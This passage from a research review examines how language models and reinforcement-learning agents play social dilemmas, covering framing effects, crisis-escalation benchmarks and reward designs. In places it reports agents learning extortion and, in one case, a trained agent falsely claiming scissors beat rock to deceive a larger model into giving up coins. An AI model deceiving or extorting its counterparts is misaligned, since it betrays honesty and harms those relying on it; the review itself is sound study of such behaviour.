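Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action each successive layer of the models favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the first three quarters of the layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 0.95 near the end, and the final layer reduced it to 0.39. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late jump, but its final layer reduced the probability only to 0.82. They could move the smaller model's choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting a single component of its internal activity.

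### Adding numbers to a story

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from stories instead, using GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios. Each scenario has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or one of four other simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The story ranks the outcomes in words. Accepting limits while the rival secretly accelerates, for example, is "by far my worst case".

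Given only the stories, two copies of the same model both cooperated in an average of 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas across 15 models. The figure was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers then added explicit numerical payoffs to the stories. Across the 14 models tested with and without them, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. Choices with the highest total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

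Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs lead models to reason in a more self-interested way. That may be right, but the versions also give the model different information. The weapons story mentions accidental escalation and moral costs, and most readers would think of the people the drones might kill. The numeric version gives only the two players' payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), so a model that defects in it isn't ignoring any victims.

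Retelling a game as a story doesn't make every model more cooperative, either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports on a public goods game, in which players choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared fund. When the game was described as a "community project initiative", Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution barely changed, rising from 93.5% to 94.0% of its tokens. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The paper concludes that phrasing did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour, which fits Llama better than o1-mini, whose share of free riders fell by about a third.

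### Multiplying every payoff

Changing the scale of the payoffs should matter even less than changing the story. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which choice is best, however many rounds the game lasts, so a player who only maximises expected payoff should make the same choices.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Pairs of agents played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese, choosing between "Option A" and "Option B". Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it received a penalty of 10 and the defector received 0. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

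The paper reports more defection overall at the lowest stakes, but the models' round-by-round choices show no common pattern. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku responded weakly and inconsistently.

Some sensitivity to scale could be reasonable if a player also cares about something the payoffs leave out. Suppose the player counts betraying a partner as a loss of 3 points, whatever the stakes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains only 2 or 1 points, depending on the partner's move, so the player cooperates. With payoffs ten times larger, defecting gains 20 or 10 points, so the player defects. This would explain why Mistral Large defected more at higher stakes, but not why GPT-4o defected less.

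A model may also appear to respond to framing or stakes when it has only misunderstood the rules. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, sometimes tried to maximise the penalties instead of minimising them.

### Framing in security crises

In a realistic crisis, it's hard to change the wording without also changing the information. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight frontier models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. The game lasted five rounds and had eight possible actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threatening to leave an alliance.

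In the basic version, 10.7% of actions were escalatory. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the share rose to 28.6%. All eight models moved in this direction, though by very different amounts. On an index that combines escalation, lying and norm violations, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.061 to 0.077 and Kimi K2.6 from 0.065 to 0.248. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 10.9% of actions were escalatory.

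Adl and Williams take the last figure as evidence that legal framing counteracts coercive framing. But the legal prompt was tested separately, without the warning about coercion, so its result shows only that legal language left escalation at the basic rate. Showing that legal framing counteracts coercive framing would require comparing games that use only the coercive wording with games that use both.

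In the English sample, 317 of the 2,572 games look like output from a program that stood in for the models during testing, and another 70 might be. Together they make up 15% of the sample. If they are spread evenly across the conditions, they are too few to produce the 18-point rise on their own, but they could have exaggerated it.

Even a clean result would not show why the models escalated. The coercive prompt changes the tone, but it also describes a more dangerous situation. A Danish government that learns its ally may use force has good reason to strengthen its defences.

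*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* made a smaller change, adding sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. One sentence said that the situation endangered the state's survival, and the next raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together they increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. Claude and the other four models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly, rising 5.4 points.

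Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. But a country's name also carries information, such as its nuclear policy. China has a no-first-use policy, which models often cited when advising it, and Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Answers in the benchmark also vary when only the order of the options changes. The researchers asked each question five times with the options shuffled, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek, the model that the added sentences affected most, was also the least consistent, with full agreement on 25%. But inconsistency doesn't fully predict sensitivity to framing. GPT and Claude both had full agreement on 47% of prompts, yet only GPT's answers changed significantly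 with the added sentences.

### Instability or missing information

A model may behave differently under a new description of the same payoffs because it has no settled way of weighing the outcomes and adopts whatever attitude the wording suggests. Alternatively, the description may convey information that the stated payoffs leave out, such as who else would get hurt or what the other player is likely to do.

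A player's expectations alone can change its best move. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 1, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts it with probability above two thirds. If a friendlier name for the game raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.75, a sensible player switches from the hare to the stag.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so no expectation about the partner makes cooperating more profitable. But the students in the Wall Street experiment played repeatedly, so they could have used the game's name to judge whether their partner was likely to return a favour. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say, so the divider has no move to predict. *Who cooperates in repeated games* cites a 2013 experiment in which framing influenced giving in this game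 less than it influenced choices in the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the idea that framing works partly by changing what players expect of each other.

A researcher could tell the explanations apart by supplying the missing information and changing only the game's name. Every prompt would give the value of each outcome, including harm to outsiders, and say what the other player had already done. Some runs would call the game the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game. If names matter only because they convey information, the model should behave the same way under both. If its behavior differs between the names by more than it varies between identical runs, its disposition is unstable.

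Lekeas and Stamatopoulos came fairly close to running this test, and their result suggests that behaviour is unstable when the labels change. Their models behaved differently under different labels even though they had the complete payoff table and could see all earlier moves. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" could still have affected a model's prediction of its partner's next move.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model advises the only nuclear-armed side in the final round of a fictional conflict. Launching guarantees victory, and the other side can't retaliate. In one scenario, the model's side is already certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. When an instruction to reason in English was added to the English prompt, the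 figure rose to 93%. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese, it was 37%. Neither instruction is about the conflict, so these differences are strong evidence that this model's recommendations are unstable. Five of the nine models tested recommended launching in most runs in either language.

Touchent's prompt, though, never mentions the people the strike would kill. In the English runs, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The prompt's language may therefore affect which unstated harms appear in the model's reasoning. Touchent's experiment could test this directly if the prompt gave explicit scores for winning and for lives lost. If the English and Japanese launch rates then converged, missing information about the payoffs would explain the gap.

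## What agents trained on their own reward learn in social dilemmas

When agents train in a prisoner's dilemma with only their own payoffs as rewards, they usually learn to defect. A short calculation shows why.

### Why the gradient points to defection

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the agent's expected payoff in a round is

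3*pq* + 0*p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*

Many learning methods follow a gradient, which is the rate at which the expected payoff changes as the agent adjusts its policy. If *q* stays fixed, raising *p* changes the expected payoff at a rate of −(1 + *q*), which is negative for every *q*, so the agent always gains by cooperating less. The rate is −1 against a partner that always defects and −2 against one that always cooperates, matching the gains of 1 and 2 from defecting in the payoff table.

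The agent's payoff depends more on its partner's choice than on its own, since it rises with the partner's probability of cooperating, *q*, at a rate of 4 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's own probability of cooperating. That rate is at least 3. Two agents that cooperate half the time earn 2.25 each. As they follow their gradients, both cooperate less, and each gains a little from its own change but loses more from its partner's, until both earn 1. The loss doesn't appear in either agent's gradient, because each gradient treats the partner's behaviour as fixed.

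### Why repetition alone doesn't help

In a repeated game, possible future cooperation gives an agent a reason to cooperate now only if its partner already reciprocates. If the partner cooperates with probability *q* regardless of what happened before, the agent's choice has no effect on later rounds. The gradient is then −(1 + *q*) in every round, however long the game lasts.

Suppose instead that the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by *d* after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + *q* in this round and raises it by *d*(4 − *p*) in the next, ignoring discounting. If both cooperate about half the time, cooperating increases the agent's total payoff only if *d* is above 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. The partner would have to cooperate about 72% of the time after the agent cooperates and 28% after it defects. If the partner is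 a new learner that starts by moving at random, *d* is initially zero.

Training against a partner that doesn't react doesn't teach an agent to reciprocate either. The agent loses as much reward by cooperating after the partner cooperates as after the partner defects, so training reduces both kinds of cooperation. Any reciprocity the agent had by chance disappears along with the rest of its cooperation.

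Cooperation can still be stable if agents somehow reach it. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined the 16 policies that respond to each possible previous round with a definite move. They looked for policies that are the best response to themselves after every possible previous round, so that two learners using them would have no reason to change. Only three generally qualify:

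- Always defect.
- Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift does not qualify because it would need a discount factor above 1. Grim qualifies if players value the future enough, and always defecting qualifies however much they value it. Tit-for-tat fails because, after a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round, although either could bring both back to 3 per round by forgiving once.

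The repeated game has both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, and agents that start out not reciprocating tend to end up at the uncooperative one.

### Small networks, apples and wolves

Early experiments are mostly consistent with this. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) cite a 1996 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites as showing that small neural networks trained independently tend to end up always defecting.

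In richer games, the outcome also depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. They varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained independent deep Q-networks for 40 million steps in each setting.

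Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival.

Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents from the mild settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings and played them against each other to find out what kind of dilemma this was. The average rewards gave a two-by-two payoff table for each setting. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents each did better than a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one, because they took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples.

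In the researchers' other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the group bonus or the reward distance was larger. Sometimes they met first and then hunted, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

Larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. In each game, the extra capacity helped agents learn the more difficult behaviour. Defection is harder in Gathering because hitting the other agent with a beam takes aim, while collecting apples hardly depends on the other agent. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, but hunting together takes coordination. Both games produced prisoner's dilemma payoff tables, so nobody could have predicted these opposite effects from the payoffs alone.

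### Language models trained on their own payoffs

Small networks start with no social habits, whereas language models have learned from human writing and often cooperate before any training on a game. Piche and colleagues tested whether this head start survives reinforcement learning. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games, each lasting ten rounds:

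- **The prisoner's dilemma** used the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. The prompt did not name the game, and the actions were called A and B.
- **Split No-Comm** had two players dividing hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item was worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players could see all the values. They submitted claims simultaneously, and if the claims added up to too much, each received a proportional share.
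- **Trust-and-Split** had two players dividing ten coins. Each held a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10 and the other valued it at 1. Each sent one message before making a claim.

The agents learned independently, each with its own payoff as the reward, using a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO compares an agent's return with the average from other games that began the same way, then makes the choices from better-than-average games more likely.

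Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above the greedy payoff, which is what two defectors earn, and fell to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before collapsing to it, while Llama and Gemma started with poor scores and went straight to greedy play.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. An agent's honesty in its messages is therefore a poor sign that it will cooperate afterward.

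Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. These agents learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more, and earned 49.9 each per round when paired with each other. Greedy agents, which were trained on their own payoff, exploited them. In those pairings the greedy agents earned 50.6 and the cooperative agents earned 17.5, less than the 27.5 that two greedy agents each earn together.

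### Teaching reciprocity through the update rule

For agents that could do both, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Standard training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term that also depends on the partner's advantage:

credit at time *t* = *A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

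Here *A* is the agent's own advantage, *B* is the partner's, *γ* is the discount factor, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for the agent. The rule gives extra credit to actions that help the partner if things have gone well, and to actions that hurt the partner if they have gone badly.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, the values the researchers used in the prisoner's dilemma. If the sum in brackets is +2, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the sum is −2, the credit is −3.7 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent gradually learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat.

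If *β* is too small, the agents turn greedy as before. If it is too large, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split, with all agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
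| Two agents trained on the summed payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoff against own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against summed payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to greedy opponents. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, but far less than the greedy agents did.

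In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. In Split No-Comm, two of the agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players.

These averages include some failures, since two of the eight training runs in each of the two division games ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues report that the failing runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which damaged the updates and eventually the models' language. The failures may therefore be partly technical, but they also show that the method isn't yet reliable. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down.

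Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's advantages during training, though not afterward. These depend on the partner's rewards, which independent learners may not know. For example, two companies training competing agents might not share this information.

The researchers then froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it with ordinary GRPO. The new agent was rewarded only for its own payoff, yet it learned to cooperate. This fits the earlier calculation, since the partner already reciprocated and cooperating was profitable. When the opponent was instead a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the same training produced an agent that exploited it. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this.

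### Agents that shape what their partners learn

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent's learning accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential version, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its policy would affect the other agent's next learning step and adjusts its policy accordingly. In self-play, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

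An agent that can influence its partner's learning can use that influence to exploit the partner. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With the usual payoffs, a partner that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, one that alternates averages 1.7, and one that always defects earns 1. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, which earns the agent 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion.

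When two agents both use this policy, each cooperates only 60% as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both end up with a payoff of 1. Either one would then earn more by becoming more generous.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These agents observe a series of games in which the partner updates its policy between games, and they maximise their reward over the whole series. Against ordinary independent learners, the agents learned extortion, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

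Cooperation also emerged when far-sighted, aware agents trained with short-sighted, naive ones from the start, but not when every agent was aware. In the all-aware group, agents no longer saw their partners learning between games, so they got no evidence that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour, and they stayed in mutual defection.

This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates a partner that starts with the real partner's policy and then takes some naive learning steps. After only a few steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like another LOLA agent, which pushes both towards cooperation. After many steps, it behaves like a naive learner, so each LOLA agent tries to extort the other and both earn little.

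Small details of the update rule can also affect whether agents defect. Naive learners update from many parallel games, so a single move has only a tiny effect on what they learn. Meulemans and colleagues' method adds up these effects across the games. Two alternative rules gave too much weight to the current game, and agents trained with them defected, despite having the same network and a mixed group.

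*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The researchers first trained two copies of Gemma-2-2B independently with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another standard reinforcement learning method. Both learned to defect and earned 1 per round. The researchers then made one agent a shaper, which had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt and updated only after its partner had updated five times. The shaper steered its partner towards outcomes that the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the result for both agents.

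### Changing a partner without seeing its rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tried to get self-interested learners to cooperate without access to their rewards. An agent using their method, RQA, predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then estimates the partner's outcome by swapping the two players' moves in its own value function. The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value, and a hostile policy by subtracting it.

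The cooperative policy on its own is easy to exploit. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues used, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. The agent cooperates even when it expects its partner to defect, because the combined payoff is 4 (0 + 4) if it cooperates and 2 (1 + 1) if it defects. Against a PPO learner, the agent earned 0.7 per round and the learner earned 3.7.

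The full method therefore switches between the policies. The agent keeps track of how far its partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the shortfall passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of rounds and then returns to cooperation. The table shows the two players' combined payoff:

| Game | Maximum | Two PPO learners | PPO learner with a switching RQA agent |
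|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

(In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other.)

The RQA agent's cooperative policy includes an estimate of its partner's payoff, so the agent is not purely self-interested. But the PPO learner had the same reward in both pairings, and it learned to cooperate when its partner began to punish defection. Both agents were still learning in these runs, so the PPO learner didn't need a partner that had already learned to reciprocate.

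Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a game where agents earn rewards for picking apples but must also clean a river for the apples to grow. Two PPO learners had a combined score of 14, compared with 16 for a PPO learner with a switching partner and 18 with a purely cooperative one. The scores varied too much between runs to rank the methods confidently, but punishment plausibly helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

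### Cooperation without retaliation

Some very simple learners cooperate even though they can't reciprocate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studied Q-learners with no memory of past moves, partly because pricing software that cooperated this way could keep prices high. Each learner stores only its estimates of the value of cooperating and of defecting. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally a random one.

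The two learners play a game in which each has $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally. At *g* = 1.8, both players end up with $3.60 if they both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains only $0.20 by defecting, whatever the other does.

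In simulations, the learners settled on defection when *g* was low. When it was high, they cooperated most of the time, with occasional periods of defection. The cycle works as follows:

1. While both cooperate, each learner's estimate for cooperating stays high, because it reflects a cooperative partner.
2. Each learner occasionally tries defecting at random and earns slightly more, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises until it is the higher of the two.
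3. One learner starts to defect regularly. Its partner now earns little by cooperating and soon defects as well.
4. Both now defect nearly every round, so their estimates for defecting quickly fall towards the poor payoff of mutual defection.
5. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it remain high from the earlier period. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it.

The two learners experiment independently, but their estimates of each action's value rise and fall together because each one's payoff depends on both players' moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", and it happens without either learner punishing the other. It depends on each learner mistakenly comparing a recent estimate of the value of defecting with an outdated estimate of the value of cooperating.

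Too much experimentation prevents the cycle, because it keeps both estimates up to date. In a continuous-time version of the model with identical starting estimates, cooperation at *g* = 1.8 is possible only if the learners choose at random less than two thirds of the time.

Learners can also keep defecting for a long time if their initial estimates are unfavourable, as *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) showed. To escape, both learners have to try cooperating at about the same time, because one that cooperates alone gets a bad result. Random variation in each player's payoffs makes this harder. Compte also found that a self-interested designer may benefit from giving a learner a fixed bias towards cooperation, because this makes long periods of defection rarer and shorter.

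Learners that remember the previous round can reach a more stable kind of cooperation. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that such learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The learners must start with optimistic estimates for cooperating. As they defect, their estimate for defecting falls below their untested estimate for cooperating, so they try cooperating. Both copies use the same table of estimates, so without random exploration they switch together and neither exploits the other.

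The shared table makes coordination much easier than for separate learners. The proof also doesn't apply to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where win-stay, lose-shift would again need a discount factor above 1. Bertrand and colleagues ran their experiments on the investment game with *g* = 1.8, where the temptation to defect is much smaller.

The payoffs and the reward therefore limit what agents are likely to learn, but the learning rule helps determine which outcome they reach. When Banchio and Mantegazza made their Q-learners revise the estimates for both actions at the same speed, including the action not taken, the outdated estimate disappeared and the learners defected, even though the game and the reward were the same. Piche and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in the prisoner's dilemma, where their language models averaged 2.96 per round with the extra term in the update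 rule and 1 without it.

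## Rewards that include other agents' payoffs

Agents trained only on their own payoff tend to defect, so a designer may add the partner's payoff to the reward with a positive weight *w*. A large weight makes cooperation the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but the effect of a moderate weight is less obvious.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to chicken

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators each receive a reward of 3 + 3*w*, and two defectors each receive 1 + *w*. If only one player defects, the defector's reward is 5 and the cooperator's is 5*w*.

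| *w* | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | Cooperation dominant |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, which requires *w* above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, which requires *w* above 2/3. Between these values the game is chicken, and each agent would prefer to defect while the other cooperates.

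Learning tends to turn this into a fixed division of roles. At *w* = 1/2, an agent's reward changes at a rate of 1 − 1.5*q* as its own probability of cooperating rises, where *q* is its partner's probability of cooperating. If one agent cooperates 70% of the time and the other 60%, the rate is +0.1 for the first and −0.05 for the second, so the first learns to cooperate more and the second less. The gap grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects. Their combined payoff is then 5, compared with 2 if both defected, but all of it goes to the defector.

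A selfish partner can exploit such an agent. Above *w* = 1/4, the agent cooperates even with someone who always defects, and so earns 0 when it could have earned 1. (Piche and colleagues' language models trained on the summed payoff lost to greedy ones in the same way.)

In general, greed disappears when *w* exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), and fear disappears when it exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). In Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with a growth factor of 1.8, both thresholds are 1/9, so a small weight removes both at once and the game never becomes chicken as *w* increases.

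### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Concern for others is less risky in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the reward

(1 − *α*) × own payoff + *α* × partner's payoff

An *α* of 0.5 weighs both payoffs equally and leads to the same choices as *w* = 1.

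In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 1, an agent that gives its partner's payoff weight *w* should hunt the stag if its partner will do so with probability above 2/(3 + 3*w*). This threshold falls from 2/3 for a selfish agent (*w* = 0) to 1/3 at *w* = 1, because the agent also counts the 3 points its partner would lose by hunting the stag alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting the stag. A prosocial agent hunts the stag even when it is not sure its partner will, and the partner, seeing this, becomes more willing to do the same. Even a designer who cares only about one agent's payoff may therefore do better by making that agent prosocial. In simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

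The effect was weaker in larger groups. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-player game, the group's success depended on the agent that put in the least effort, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

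The researchers also built several games on a five-by-five grid. One is called Escalation, although it involves no conflict. Two agents each earn a point by stepping together onto a marked square, and then a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak, the game ends and the other pays a penalty proportional to the streak's length, so cooperation becomes riskier the longer it lasts.

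Suppose the penalty has reached 9 points, neither agent loses points if both leave at once, and agents look only one step ahead. A selfish agent should continue if its partner will continue with probability above 0.9. An agent with *w* = 1 also counts the 9 points its partner would lose if abandoned, so it should continue if that probability is above 0.45. In the experiments, higher penalties reduced coordination and prosocial rewards increased it, both in Escalation and in a version based on Pong.

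A prosocial reward helps only if the agents come across the cooperative behaviour while exploring. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and injures any agent that meets it alone. The two agents rarely reached it together by chance, so when only one was prosocial, it learned to run away just as the other did. The prosocial reward helped more in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, because agents moving at random often picked ripe ones.

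Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They add that rewards depending on other agents vary more, which can slow learning, and that selfishness is better when the partner won't adapt.

### Envy and guilt

A fixed *w* treats an agent the same whether it is ahead of its partner or behind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, separated the two cases, using a model that economists had developed for people. With two players, the reward is

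own payoff − *α* × (amount behind the other) − *β* × (amount ahead of the other)

In larger groups, the two penalties are averages over the other players. The researchers loosely describe *α* as envy and *β* as guilt. With two players, guilt works like a positive *w* of *β*/(1 − *β*) while the agent is ahead, and envy works like a negative *w* of −*α*/(1 + *α*) while it is behind.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a lone defector's reward is 5 − 5*β* and a lone cooperator's is −5*α*. If *β* (guilt) is above 0.4, an agent facing a cooperator does better by cooperating. An agent facing a defector still does better by defecting, and *α* (envy) widens that gap, so the fear of being exploited remains. Guilt this strong therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt rather than chicken, and two guilty agents can settle on cooperation.

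Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, as in the similar CleanUp-Lite, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, agents can fine one another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes the fine. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game.

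Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents were guilty, two of them regularly cleaned the river. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this gives the others more apples. Envy didn't help, since fining another agent doesn't make the river cleaner.

In Harvest, guilt produced only a small improvement, but a single envious agent could keep the orchard alive by fining those who took too much. But the fines used up a huge share of the group's reward, and a designer who counted only the surviving apples would miss most of this loss.

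Overpicking is rewarded immediately but does its damage much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Guilt and envy penalise inequality as soon as it appears, and their benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed these penalties.

Guilty agents were still easy to exploit in Cleanup, because clean water helps every agent that picks apples, including those that never clean. The method therefore needed every agent in the group to be guilty.

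### Mixing selfish and altruistic agents

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* asked whether a group does better when its members care about one another to different degrees. It represents each agent's preference as an angle, calculated as

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

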